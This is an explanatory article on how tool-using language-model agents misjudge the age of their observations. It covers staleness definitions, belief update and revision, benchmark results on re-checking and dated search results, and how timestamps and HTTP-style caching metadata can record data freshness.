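# How tool-using AI agents should handle the age of their observations

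## What makes an observation stale

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by choosing actions and reading the results. Much of its information comes from observations it made minutes, hours or weeks earlier, and the world keeps changing in the meantime. Designers of robots, databases and web caches have worked on this problem for decades. Language-model agents add a difficulty, because the text the model receives does not show how long ago an observation arrived.

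Suppose a wholesaler uses such an agent to answer customers. At 09:00 the agent looks up a pump in the inventory system and reads "142 in stock". It then does other work. At 13:00 a customer asks for 100 pumps, and the agent promises them based on the 09:00 figure, but the warehouse has only 37 left.

The lookup was a *tool call*, in which the model wrote a request and the software around it ran the request and returned the result as text. That text joined the agent's *context*, the text a language model receives at each step, including earlier tool outputs. At 09:00, the inventory system took its result from a *cache*, a stored copy that saves querying the warehouse every time, instead of making a new count. It had filled the cache from *telemetry*, the measurements the warehouse sends on a schedule. If the agent had also saved a note about the pumps for next week, that note would be a *stored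 memory*. All of these are observations, meaning readings of the world that an agent holds.

An observation's *age* is the time since the observed state was true at its source. It is *stale* when it no longer matches what the source would return now. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, write the second definition out for a resource R, such as a file, that an agent read at step i. The observation oᵢ is stale at a later step j if it is still in the context Cⱼ and a new read would give something else:

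stale(oᵢ, j) ⟺ oᵢ ∈ Cⱼ and oᵢ ≠ readⱼ(R)

In one example, an agent reads a shop's configuration file and finds that orders of 100 or more ship free. Somebody then lowers the threshold to 50, but the agent relies on its earlier reading and tells a customer that an order of 60 does not qualify.

The formula does not include age. Age is only evidence that an observation is stale, and the strength of that evidence depends on the kind of fact. A share price can go stale in a second, while a figure for the Earth's radius can stay in context for a year without going stale.

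To *re-check* is to read the source again before relying on an earlier observation. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) distinguish *over-reliance*, using an observation that the agent should have re-checked, from *under-reliance*, re-checking one that it could have used. Over-reliance produces wrong answers, and under-reliance wastes time and money. Both terms apply to the agent's decision, whatever its outcome. If a delivery had come in at noon, the promise of 100 pumps would have held, but the agent would still have relied too much on the 142. Cheng and colleagues used human judgments to determine when an agent should re-check. At least five people judged each case, across 76 scenarios that range from archives and regulations through bookings and forecasts to stock markets and live bidding.

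Other writers use "stale" differently. Under the IETF's *HTTP Caching*, the internet standard for web caches, a stored response is stale once its age reaches a set lifetime, even if nothing has changed. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) calls any tool output stale if it is more than a certain number of turns old, but acknowledges that it may still be useful. Both definitions are rules of thumb for guessing whether an observation no longer matches the current state, which can only be confirmed by checking again.

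### Four moments

Age is easy to get wrong because the moment an agent receives a reading is only one of four that matter. In the stock case they might run like this:

| Time | Event | Moment |
|---|---|---|
| 08:10 | The warehouse finishes a count: 142 pumps | The state is true |
| 08:30 | The warehouse sends the count to the inventory system | The source reports it |
| 09:00 | The agent's tool call returns "142 in stock" | The agent receives it |
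| 13:05 | The order system tries to reserve 100 pumps | The action takes effect |

An agent that measures the figure's age from its own tool call to its decision at 13:00 gets four hours, but the figure is four hours and 55 minutes old when the order system acts on it.

Part of the difference arises before the agent asks. The web standard measures age from when the server generates a response, so a page generated now from last night's stock count has an age of zero by that measure. The cache adds its own delay, and it can also defeat a re-check, which is useful only if it reaches the source. If the agent had asked again at 09:01, the inventory system would have returned the same cached 142, even if the warehouse had just sold fifty.

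An application may send a value that the model never receives, or receives but does not understand. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026), which builds test environments that change in the middle of a task, keeps separate records of the page the application served and the observation that reached the model, and treats neither as proof that the model understood it. In its clinic-booking task, the session's location changes only after the agent has seen it, because otherwise the agent would never have held the old location. With a cache, an observation can already be stale when it arrives.

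The last part of an observation's age, from when the agent receives it to when the resulting action takes effect, includes the time the model spends thinking. Developers usually train reasoning models in environments that stay paused during that time. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) describes an environment that keeps changing while the agent reasons, so each action applies to whatever state the environment has reached by then. Most environments outside training also change while the agent reasons.

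### Errors that look like staleness

A wrong number in an agent's context need not be a stale one, and the remedy depends on which it is.

The warehouse may have miscounted. If the shelf held 124 pumps but the scanner recorded 142, the reading was wrong from the start. A re-check would return 142 again and seem to confirm it. Only an independent source, such as a person counting the pumps on the shelf, would reveal the error.

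An agent may be relying on a fact it never looked up. A language model learns many facts during training, and some of them go out of date while its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. The agent has no earlier reading of such a fact to repeat and no record of when it was last true, so it needs to make a first observation.

Somebody may have tampered with the record, in which case even an observation made a second ago can be false. Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) warn in *ChronoState* that an attacker can also manipulate the timestamps in a prompt if the system mixes them with untrusted text. Kadu and colleagues avoid this issue in their tests by changing only the application's own records and planting no hostile instructions.

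The agent may also have damaged the value itself. *ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies tool outputs that come with conditions of use, such as a signed download link that works only for a limited time and only if every character is intact. Such a link can fail because it has expired or because the agent dropped part of it while copying. Getting a new link fixes the expiry, but the agent may make the same copying error again.

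The problem most similar to staleness is failing to use an update the agent already has. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) study models that have both the old and new values of something in context and answer with the old one. In open models, the researchers could often recover the new value from the model's internal state even when it gave the wrong answer. A similar failure occurs with stored memories. In one case from *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of outdated memories, a user has moved from Seattle to Austin, but the memory system ranks the Seattle entry first and the best Austin entry tenth, and the agent opens with advice about Seattle. Checking the source again would help little in these cases, because the agent already has the right value.

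### Update and revision

Suppose the agent re-checks at 13:00 and reads 37. If the warehouse sold 105 pumps during the morning, the earlier figure was correct when it was recorded, and a report on opening stock that the agent based on it is still accurate. If somebody has instead corrected a miscount, both the earlier figure and the report are wrong, and that scanner's other counts may be wrong too.

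Logicians distinguish *belief update*, which responds to a change in the world, from *belief revision*, which corrects a mistake. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon worked out the difference in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992). According to Aravanis's *Relevance in Belief Update* (2021), Keller and Winslett had noticed it in 1985.

Katsuno and Mendelzon give the example of a room with a table, a book and a magazine. An observer at the door can see that either the book or the magazine is on the table, but not both, and the light is too poor to tell which. A robot then follows an order to put the book on the floor, and does nothing if the book is already there. What should the observer believe now?

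The standard rules for revision, which Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed in 1985, preserve as much of the old belief as the new fact allows. Suppose an observer knows that exactly one of two items, a book and a magazine, is on a table, and an action then ensures that the book is not. The old belief is consistent with the new fact, so the observer keeps both and concludes that the magazine is on the table. But if the book was the one on the table, the magazine would have had to move there by itself, as Aravanis remarks. Update avoids this error by considering each possibility separately. If the book was on the table, the table is now empty; if the magazine was, it is still there. The observer therefore knows that the book is off the table but not whether the magazine is on it. An agent could easily make the mistake that update avoids. For example, it might know that one of two servers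 holds a lock, order server A to release it, and wrongly conclude that server B must have it.

One repair is to attach a time to each belief, an approach that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* credits to the same two authors. "142 in stock at 08:10" and "37 in stock at 13:00" do not contradict each other, so an agent can keep both. A correction to the morning's count differs from a new count because it concerns the stock at 08:10.

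Dates also make the distinction between a static world and a changing one less clear. In *Belief Update Revisited*, Lang (2007) argues that revision works well in a changing world once beliefs have dates. Suppose either Alice or Bob is in the office, but not both, and you see Bob walk out. Bob was the one in the office, so Alice is not there. Update cannot reach that conclusion because it never uses a new observation to rule out a possible past, so it carries forward the possibility that Alice was in. Lang concludes that update has a narrower use than its name suggests, which is to describe the effect of an action whose result nobody has observed.

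Lang's account suits agents. After an agent sends an instruction but before it reads anything back, it should use update, working out what the action would do in each possible case. After a fresh reading, it should reason with time-stamped facts, since the reading may also correct its view of the past. Update and revision differ little formally. Bonanno (2024), in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, finds that the rules for revision largely match those for a strong form of update, with two of them made stricter. The logic therefore can't settle whether the stock fell or the count was wrong, so the agent needs to know what could have changed the number.

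### What causes the change

An agent's own actions can make its observations stale. If an agent reads that 142 pumps are in stock and then reserves 100, the record of that tool call in its context is evidence that the reading is stale. The agent can calculate that 42 are left, but this is a prediction until it reads the stock again, because the reservation may have failed or someone else may have bought pumps. Some effects of an agent's actions also come later. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work in a simulated world that changes by itself, distinguishes events caused by the agent's actions from events that would have happened anyway. An agent that has sent invitations knows that replies will come, but it doesn't know when.

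Changes by other actors are harder to detect, since they leave no trace in the agent's context. A colleague might edit a file, another agent might book the room, or a customer might buy the pumps on the website. Any evidence of the change is at the source, which may keep a version number, a modification date or a log of events. *LiveGeo* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with maps and places, represents such changes as dated events on a timeline that advances regardless of what the agent asks or decides. Some events have an end as well as a beginning. If a road closes at noon and reopens at three, a morning note that it is open is stale at one o'clock and correct again at four.

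An observation can also go stale without anyone doing anything, as when a cache expires, a quota resets or a deadline passes. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the case of a user who books a medical check-up for May 6 and returns to the conversation on June 5 to ask how to plan the evening. On May 5 the right answer would have been about fasting. By June 5 the appointment has passed, and the notes don't record whether the user went. The correct reading of the record has changed from "upcoming" to "passed, outcome unknown", while the record, the question and the evidence have all stayed the same. Su and colleagues call this kind of change *time-driven*.

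The formula from Liu and colleagues does not cover this case. A new read of the booking would return the same text, so by that test the observation is not stale. But the agent's conclusion that an appointment lies ahead is stale, and the agent has to check today's date to find this out. Changes of this kind are the only ones an agent can predict, because the record contains the date or expiry time and the agent can compare it with the current time. For a plain expiry, this comparison does not need a language model. Siavoshian and colleagues trained a language model to take elapsed time into account, and even they say that ordinary code is more reliable for the job.

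### Why a language model has no clock

All of this assumes that the agent has the current time and the time of each observation. By default, a language model has neither. It processes text as a sequence of *tokens*, chunks of a few characters each, and its *positional encodings* mark where each token stands in the sequence. Siavoshian and colleagues point out that this order is not elapsed time. The model can work out that the stock figure came before the customer's request, but not whether ten seconds or four hours passed between them.

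The model does not run between steps. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes it as alternating between standby and activity, with nothing to register how long the standby lasted. The length of a user's message is a poor guide to that time, since a short message may have taken ten minutes to write and a long one may have been pasted in a second. The model can better judge how long its own output took, because it produces text at a fairly steady speed. When asked which of two responses had taken longer to generate, with no timing information, the six models tested in the paper were right in 67 to 92 percent of cases. But the model can't detect a wait from the length of the text, because a tool that runs for three hours and returns "done" adds about as much text as one that returns at once.

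An old tool output looks exactly like a new one unless someone has written a time beside it. The software gives the model its context again at each step, so a result of "142 in stock" from 09:01 appears as the same text at 13:00 and still reads as a statement about current stock.

The web standard requires a cache without a clock to validate each stored response with the server every time it uses it. An agent that did the same with everything in its context would get little else done, so it needs the time supplied in its text or through a tool. Knowing the time may not be enough, though. Many of the agents that Su and colleagues tested checked the clock, noted in their reasoning that the date of an appointment had passed, and still told the user to prepare for it.

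## How language-model agents misjudge elapsed time

Agents often ignore elapsed time even when every message in their context has a timestamp. The most detailed evidence comes from TicToc, a set of test conversations that Cheng and colleagues built to compare agents' and people's decisions about re-checking.

### How TicToc works

Every TicToc conversation ends with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again. The user might ask for the same information again, ask for a comparison of two items that the agent looked up in separate turns, ask about one entry in a list, or need a calculation based on an earlier figure. In scenarios where the agent can also make changes, the user might retry a failed booking, ask whether a successful one still holds, repeat a request as if they had forgotten making it, or keep booking until no slots are left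 and then ask for one more.

The researchers wrote an example of each type by hand for each scenario, and OpenAI's GPT-4o generated 50 conversations per scenario from these examples. GPT-4.1 filtered out conversations whose last question hinted at the right choice, with a phrase such as "try again now", and those in which elapsed time made no difference. The researchers checked the rest themselves and kept 1,864.

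Each message carries a date and time. The delays between early messages imitate normal reading and typing speeds. The gap before the final question comes in three sizes, which depend on how quickly things change in the scenario:

| Time sensitivity | Examples | Small gap | Medium gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (29 scenarios) | Regulations, patent records | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
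| Medium (25 scenarios) | Hotel rooms, weather forecasts | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| High (22 scenarios) | Share orders, live auctions | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

These are averages, and the actual gaps vary around them.

Using three gaps for each conversation gave 5,592 samples. Students and paid crowd workers judged whether the agent should answer directly (0 points), probably answer directly (1), probably call the tool (2) or call the tool (3). Cheng and colleagues kept only samples whose average score, from at least five judgments, was below 0.5 (clearly favoring a direct answer) or above 2.5 (clearly favoring a tool call). (The paper reverses these cut-offs at one point, which conflicts with its own scoring scheme.) That left 3,016 samples. People preferred a tool call in 1,112 and a direct answer in 1,904.

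This procedure discarded nearly half the samples and kept the ones that are easy, at least for people, so hard judgment calls can't explain a low score.

The agent's choices are judged against human preference, though. The conversations are synthetic, so there is no real auction to look up. An agent that reuses a three-hour-old price when people wanted a re-check counts as wrong, even though nobody knows whether a new bid had come in. This standard is sensible in one respect, because an agent has to decide whether to re-check before it knows what the source would return. But a high score would show only that the agent shares people's expectations about how fast things change, and those expectations may be wrong, for example about how often a bank adjusts its interest rates. Tests such as EnvOS, which alter an application in the middle of a task, can measure whether an agent notices a real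 change.

### The score and the results

Cheng and colleagues score each model by its *normalized alignment rate* (NAR), which gives equal weight to the two kinds of sample:

NAR = ½ × (TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP))

Here TP is the number of samples in which people wanted a tool call and the model made one, and FN is the number in which they wanted one and the model didn't make it. TN is the number in which people wanted a direct answer and the model made no call, and FP is the number in which they wanted a direct answer but the model made a call.

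Suppose people want a tool call in 100 samples and a direct answer in 200. An agent calls the tool in 40 of the 100 and in 60 of the 200. It makes the preferred choice in 40 percent of the first group and 70 percent of the second, so its NAR, the average of the two rates, is 55 percent. Suppose timestamps then make the agent more cautious, and it calls the tool in 60 of the 100 and 90 of the 200. The two rates become 60 and 55 percent, and the NAR rises only to 57.5 percent. The agent makes 50 more calls, but 30 of them are in samples where people wanted a direct answer.

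An agent scores 50 percent whether it always calls the tool, never calls it, or decides by coin flip. Under plain accuracy, an agent that never re-checked anything would score higher, because it would agree with people on 63 percent of TicToc's 3,016 samples.

Cheng and colleagues tested 18 models, including several from OpenAI and open models from the Qwen, Llama and Ministral families. Without timestamps, the three versions of each conversation are identical, so most models did about as well as chance, and the best scored just above 55 percent. Each model tended to favor one response. Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral-8B called a tool almost every time, while the OpenAI and Qwen models mostly answered directly.

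With timestamps, the OpenAI models and some of the larger Qwen3 models improved noticeably, but no model scored above 65 percent. Scores were about equally low in slow-changing and fast-changing scenarios.

### Why timestamps help so little

With timestamps, most models made more tool calls in both kinds of sample, as in the example above. The timestamps seem to have made these models more cautious in general. A model that used them correctly would have made more calls where people wanted them and fewer elsewhere.

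Telling models how much time has passed helps them little. Cheng and colleagues added the elapsed time to the message in the form "2 minutes passed", and most models did no better than with timestamps alone. The few that improved gained 1 to 4 percentage points. Calculating the gap between two dates was evidently not the main obstacle. The models failed to combine that gap with some idea of how quickly this kind of fact changes.

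Cheng and colleagues suggest that models instead treat the number of turns as a sign of how stale an observation is. Models called tools more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps, and their NAR dipped in conversations of 13 turns or more. Longer conversations might also have had longer gaps, so the researchers compared conversations whose final gaps were similar, at around three minutes or around three days. The pattern held in both groups. An agent that relied on the number of turns would treat a good reading as old after twenty quick messages in five minutes. The wholesaler's agent, which might handle only two or three messages between 09:00 and 13:00, would treat its stock figure as recent.

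Letting the Qwen3 models write out their reasoning before acting also brought little or no improvement. Between 1 and 3.2 percent of the reasoning traces, depending on the model, cited a timestamp, and only 9 to 16 percent contained any word related to time, such as "date" or "hour". A trace may not include everything that influences a model's choice, but these figures and the low scores together suggest that the models rarely considered elapsed time.

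Some models also decided on one choice in their reasoning and then made the other. Qwen3-1.7B concluded that it should answer directly and then called a tool anyway in 25 percent of samples, and these reversals caused 61 percent of its unnecessary calls. Larger models did this less often. In the three largest Qwen3 models it affected no more than 2 percent of samples, so it can't account for their poor results. The opposite reversal, deciding on a call and then not making it, was rare in all but the smallest model.

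Models may still be able to use timestamps. Cheng and colleagues found that prompts with worked examples helped a few advanced models, and that fine-tuning on human choices greatly improved the small open models they trained.

### Newer models

TicToc (Cheng et al.) appeared in the proceedings of a July 2026 conference, but it covers only models from 2025 or earlier. Nobody appears to have published a rerun on 2026 models, which may exceed the 65 percent ceiling. Other tests of newer models have found related errors, with large differences between models.

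The closest study is by Su and colleagues (November 2026), whose medical check-up example appeared above. They collected 940 responses from five models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5, in similar conversations about appointments such as visa interviews and thesis defences. Four of the models each answered at least 69 of 70 simple date questions correctly. When the appointment had passed and the prompt left out the current date, those four called a clock tool in 105 of 112 cases. But the model still treated the appointment as upcoming in 42 of the 92 responses that followed a clock call and that the judges could classify.

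The researchers then pooled 346 responses about past appointments for which they could read the model's reasoning. In 342, the model noted in its reasoning that the date had passed, but in 116 of those it still presented the appointment as upcoming in its answer. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that Qwen3 rarely mentioned time in its reasoning. The error rate varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the error in 58 of 87 responses and Qwen3.5 in 53 of 88, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made it in none of 84. The gap between the two DeepSeek versions suggests that the fault can be fixed, and that results for one model are a poor guide to the next.

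Across 118 matched pairs of responses, putting the current date in the prompt cut the number that treated the appointment as upcoming from 71 to 28. Stating outright that the appointment date had passed cut it from 73 to 0 across 123 pairs. Spelling out the elapsed time hardly helped in TicToc, but that hint leaves more for the model to infer. A model told that three hours have passed must still judge whether an auction price lasts that long, whereas "the date has passed" is already the conclusion it needs.

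A longer absence did not make the model less likely to treat a past appointment as upcoming. With a clock reading inserted before its answer, the model made this error in 18 of 93 responses after 30 days and 30 of 93 after 120 days. Correcting the error could also expose another, in which the model implied that the user had attended. Of the 189 responses that followed an explicit statement that the date had passed, 102 used wording associated with a completed event, although nothing in the record showed whether the user had attended. This count somewhat overstates the problem because it includes hedged mentions.

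More recent models have trouble too. *Words to World* (2026) reports results on SimuHome, an environment that keeps changing while the agent observes and reasons. Agents had to schedule actions, track pending ones and check that each had worked in time. In 15 tasks with time requirements, Claude Opus 5 met all the requirements in 10, and OpenAI's Astra and Sol models each did so in 8. With only 15 tasks, the difference between the models means little.

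Agents also misjudge how long their own work takes. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) tested this on 68 tasks and found that estimates by GPT-5 and GPT-4o were only weakly related to actual durations. A model's training data may show how long a person needs to write a program, but the model has no access to its own speed. In August 2026, *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* reported that on one set of tasks Anthropic's Fable overestimated its running time threefold and OpenAI's Sol sevenfold. An agent with this bias might re-check a file needlessly because it estimates that an hour has passed since it last read the file, when only ten minutes have.

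### Recovering from a wrong observation

Later evidence may still correct an agent that fails to re-check. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, measured how often this happens. The study started with successful runs on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. In each run, it replaced one tool output that the answer depended on with a faulty one, then let the agent continue from that point with its tools working normally. It did this 3,175 times, with three models and six kinds of fault.

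The agent still reached the correct answer in 87.5 percent of the judged runs. In 54.8 percent, it did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. The choice of model made the most difference. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94 to 98 percent of cases, and Llama-3.3-70B in 71 to 78 percent. Agents often noticed when an output was missing or obviously irrelevant, but usually failed to notice one that was wrong but well written.

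A stale observation belongs with the well-written errors, because its text is the same as when it was true. The high recovery rate is less reassuring than it looks, because a model may have learned the answer to a Wikipedia question in training and can use that when the evidence is bad, but it can't have learned how many pumps a warehouse holds now. Silent recovery is also a problem if the agent has already passed the wrong figure to a customer or saved it in its notes, because a correct final answer doesn't fix those errors and nobody learns that they need correcting.

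Recovery was less common in *When Tools Lie* (2026), which gave agents plausible but false tool results while they solved mathematics problems. Claude Haiku's accuracy fell from 100 percent to 72 percent, and the more capable Claude Sonnet's fell from 100 percent to 81.5 percent. These figures come from fewer than 30 corrupted problems per model, so the difference between the models could be due to chance. The false result nearly always came from the first tool call, as would many readings that have had time to go stale. However, the false outputs in both experiments had never been true, and agents could not have used the age of an observation as a clue.

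### Dated search results taken as current

Web search does not fully solve the problem, because even a new search may return pages that describe the world as it was years ago.

For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters assessed 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. A fifth of the answers had significant problems with accuracy, and outdated information was among the most common of these problems. In late May 2025, three of the assistants named Francis as the current pope, though he had died in April. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. When asked about bird flu, Copilot reported that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006.

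That article was presumably correct when it came out. Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) explain in *It's High Time*, a survey of research on questions that involve time, that words such as "today" in a document refer to its date of publication. "Under way" also refers to that date, but Copilot read it as if the article were new. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noted in the EBU report that assistants also often combined articles from different stages of a developing story into one misleading account. Nearly half of the answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had significant problems, even without counting poor sourcing.

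*BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested eight models more recent than the now-old ones in that study, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, on whether they look for changes that nobody has mentioned. For example, Anne Hidalgo stopped being mayor of Paris on 28 March 2026. One question asks directly whether she is still in office. Another asks which mayors of major European capitals could sign a pledge on behalf of their cities, and an agent that suggests Hidalgo has missed the change. The researchers kept a request only if the model recommended the person all three times with search switched off. If the model then left the person out when it could search, it had most likely found the news.

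When asked directly whether someone had died, nearly all the models at high reasoning effort found the death at least 96.5 percent of the time. When the request didn't mention the death, accuracy with the providers' own search tools fell by a median of 27.5 percentage points, and agents recommended dead people as speakers and jurors. Accuracy fell less, by 15 points, for people who had left office. Phukan and colleagues suspect that models are more likely to check whether someone still holds an office because offices change hands regularly.

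Most of these errors occur because the agent doesn't run a relevant search. In a common test setup where the researchers could follow every search, the instructions gave the date and told the model to search before answering anything that might be time-sensitive. Even so, in 13 of 15 combinations of model and effort level, at least three quarters of the failures on deaths came from runs with no search that could have revealed the death. In those runs, the agent was relying on its training, not on a stale observation. Some agents did search for a person's recent activities, but they found reports from before the change and took them as evidence that the person was still in the job.

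More reasoning helped here, unlike in TicToc. In the common setup, GPT-5.4's accuracy on unmentioned deaths rose from 35.5 percent at low effort to 94.5 percent at high effort, mainly because it searched far more often. Kimi-K2.6, which already searched for most of the deaths at low effort, stayed at 78.5 percent.

An agent can receive an old page even when it does everything right. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) set up web pages, asked AI search services about them, changed the pages and asked again. They used server logs to tell whether a service had downloaded the new version or reused a stored copy. OpenAI's service began giving updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's could keep giving outdated ones for a day or more. Even after OpenAI's service had downloaded the new version, about 60 percent of its answers reflected the old one.

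The researchers found similar delays on public pages that show a steadily rising number, such as a blockchain's block count. Google's answers were almost always current, while OpenAI's were typically about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven. On homepages that change often, 7 percent of Anthropic's answers came from copies more than a week old.

An agent that repeats a search may therefore get the same stored page back, just as the wholesaler's agent would have got the cached 142. Anthropic's tool returns the time it fetched each page, but the OpenAI, xAI and Google tools returned no fetch time in these tests, so an agent using them would have had no such record of its copy's age.

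## Recording how old each observation is

An agent can take the age of an observation into account only if someone has recorded it. The best place to do so is in the tool that takes the reading, because the details are hard to recover later. In the wholesaler's case, the stock lookup might return only this:

```json
{"item": "pump", "in_stock": 142}
```

A more useful output would be:

```json
{
  "item": "pump",
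  "in_stock": 142,
  "measured_at": "2026-12-04T08:10:00Z",
  "retrieved_at": "2026-12-04T09:00:00Z",
  "version": "count-5517",
  "from_cache": true
}
```

The `measured_at` field records when the warehouse finished its count. Subtracting it from the current time gives the figure's age, which at 13:00 is four hours and 50 minutes. The `retrieved_at` field records when the agent made its tool call, which is useful for working out later what information the agent had and when.

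The `version` field identifies this particular count. If the agent repeats the call at 09:01 and gets count 5517 again, it has received the same count twice, so the second result does not confirm the first. The `from_cache` field shows that the result came from a stored copy, so a re-check must bypass the cache to reach the source.

A tool that can't determine when the state it reports was true should leave `measured_at` empty, because filling in the retrieval time would hide the fact that the observation's age is unknown. A tool that does know the time should give a timestamp, not an age. An age of "50 minutes" that is correct at 09:00 stays unchanged in the agent's context and is wrong by 10:00. With a timestamp, the software around the model can calculate the current age at every step.

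TicToc showed that many models make little use of timestamps, but ordinary code can check them. The order system could reject any promise based on a count more than an hour old, regardless of the model's output.

Existing tools often provide less than this. The sample output that Anthropic publishes for its web fetch tool includes a `retrieved_at` time, but not the content's date or version, or whether it came from a cache. *The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* (2026), by an engineer at the Japanese company Classmethod, describes one result. While the engineer was using Claude to research a new table feature in Slack, Claude mistook a cached, outdated page of documentation for the current one. According to Anthropic's *web fetch tool* documentation, versions of the tool from March 2026 onward can bypass the cache, but an agent needs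 some reason to use that option.

### Where age gets lost

Even a tool with all four fields can report the wrong measurement time, because data often passes through systems that hide its age.

Many companies run their reports on a copy of their main database that a scheduled job refreshes every night. If the job runs at 02:00, a query at 16:00 returns data that is 14 hours old. If last night's job failed, the data is 38 hours old, but the result looks the same. To show the agent how old the data is, the job can store the time of its last successful copy beside the data, and the tool can return that time with every result.

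Busy databases often have *read replicas*, copies that answer queries to take load off the main database. A replica receives each change after the main database makes it, usually within a second, but the delay can grow to minutes when the replica is overloaded. Suppose an agent reserves 100 pumps through the main database and then checks the stock on a replica. It may still see the old count of 142, conclude that the reservation failed and make it again. The tool can guard against this by returning the replica's position in the stream of changes as its version.

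When a sensor loses its connection, many dashboards keep displaying the last value it sent. A flat line at 21 degrees could mean a steady temperature or a disconnected sensor, and an agent that reads the dashboard from a screenshot can't tell which. The time of the last measurement would distinguish the two, because a working sensor keeps producing new measurements.

The source's clock, which supplies the measurement time, can also disagree with the clock the agent's software uses to calculate the observation's age. If the warehouse's clock is ten minutes fast, the 08:10 count is stamped 08:20 and looks ten minutes newer than it is. Machines that synchronize their clocks over a network usually agree to within a fraction of a second, which is close enough for stock counts. A missing time zone is more serious because it can shift a timestamp by hours.

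An agent's own software can also lose dates. When the context grows too long, the software has a model replace it with a summary, a step called *compaction*. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analyzed one day of real customers' use of a coding agent. They found 3,170 compactions in 35,037 sessions, and 99 percent of these removed more than 70 percent of the text. They did not check whether dates survived, but a summary can easily omit them. For example, "The warehouse has 142 pumps" would pass as a good summary of the longer output above, even though it leaves out the date.

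The median session in the same group was active for only 20 percent of its lifetime. Most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes, and some lasted overnight. An agent could therefore resume work in the morning from an undated summary of the previous day's readings.

When an agent combines several readings in a summary or calculation, the safest date to keep is the oldest. If it adds up the stock of three warehouses and the oldest count is from Monday, the total is only as recent as Monday's count.

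### How web caches keep track of age

Web caches solved much of this problem long before language-model agents existed. Under the IETF's caching standard, RFC 9111, a cache that reuses a stored response without checking it must add an `Age` header. The header gives the cache's estimate of how many seconds have passed since the original server generated the response or last confirmed it, including time spent in every cache along the way.

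Suppose a supplier's server generates a price page at 08:55:00 and permits reuse for 600 seconds. At 09:00:00, a cache on the agent's machine requests the page. Another cache on the route answers from its store, and the response arrives at 09:00:02 with the header `Age: 300`. The agent's cache can work out the page's age on arrival in two ways:

apparent age = max(0, arrival time − generation time) = 302 seconds

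corrected age = `Age` header + (arrival time − request time) = 300 + 2 = 302 seconds

The apparent age depends on two machines having synchronized clocks. If the server's clock is fast, the subtraction can give a negative number, which the formula replaces with zero. The corrected age avoids comparing clocks, but it is reliable only if every cache on the route maintains the `Age` header. A cautious cache uses the larger of the two ages and adds the time it has held the page, so at 09:04:02 the page is 302 + 240 = 542 seconds old.

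The cache compares this age with the page's *freshness lifetime*, the period during which it may reuse the page without asking the server. Here the server set the lifetime to 600 seconds with the instruction `max-age=600`, so the cache may reuse the page until 09:05:00. A server can also give an expiry date. If it gives neither, the cache may choose a lifetime, typically 10 percent of the time since the page last changed, so a page that has not changed for ten days would get one day.

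A server's freshness lifetime is usually a forecast that nothing important will change before it ends, but the supplier could still change its prices at 08:56. The next section explains how to estimate the chance of such a change.

Once the lifetime has ended, the cache normally has to *validate* the page before using it again. Many servers label each version of a page with an *ETag*, a short string that changes when the content does. The cache sends the ETag of its copy back to the server in a header called `If-None-Match`. If the page is still the same version, the server replies "304 Not Modified" without sending the content, and the cache resets the page's age to zero. If the page has changed, the server sends the new version. (ETags can also stop a client from overwriting a version it has not seen.)

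Agents could save a lot of text in the same way. When a re-check of a thousand-line file returns 304 (Not Modified), the tool can add one line to the context to record that the earlier reading was still current at 13:00.

Under the standard, an agent that needs a current value can send `no-cache` with its request to ask for a validated response, but caches do not have to honor such instructions from a client. An `Age` header means that the original server did not generate or validate the response for this request. A missing `Age` header does not mean that it did, since some caches may leave the header out.

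If the server is down when the cache tries to validate a page, the cache may in some circumstances return its old copy. A server can prevent this with the instruction `must-revalidate`, which makes the cache return an error instead. Under the standard, servers should use it only when skipping the check could cause incorrect operation, such as a financial transaction that silently fails to happen. An agent about to place an order is in a similar position, because an old price returned without an error would look like the result of a successful re-check.

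### Caches for tool results

Developers have begun to put caches in front of agents' tools because agents make many identical calls. Chang and colleagues also examined the 373,678 searches that a question-answering agent made in one day. Only 27 percent of the distinct queries came up more than once, but they accounted for 67.3 percent of the searches. When tested on these searches, a cache that kept results for ten minutes removed 35.2 percent of the redundant ones and saved 27 hours of search time, or 19.3 percent of the total. For an office agent that downloads web pages, a ten-minute cache removed 11.65 percent of redundant downloads.

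Chang and colleagues did not report how often a stored result differed from what a new search would have returned, so the number of errors that came with the savings is unknown. The test used the same ten-minute lifetime for all questions, which is probably safe for a question about medieval history but not for one about a football match in progress.

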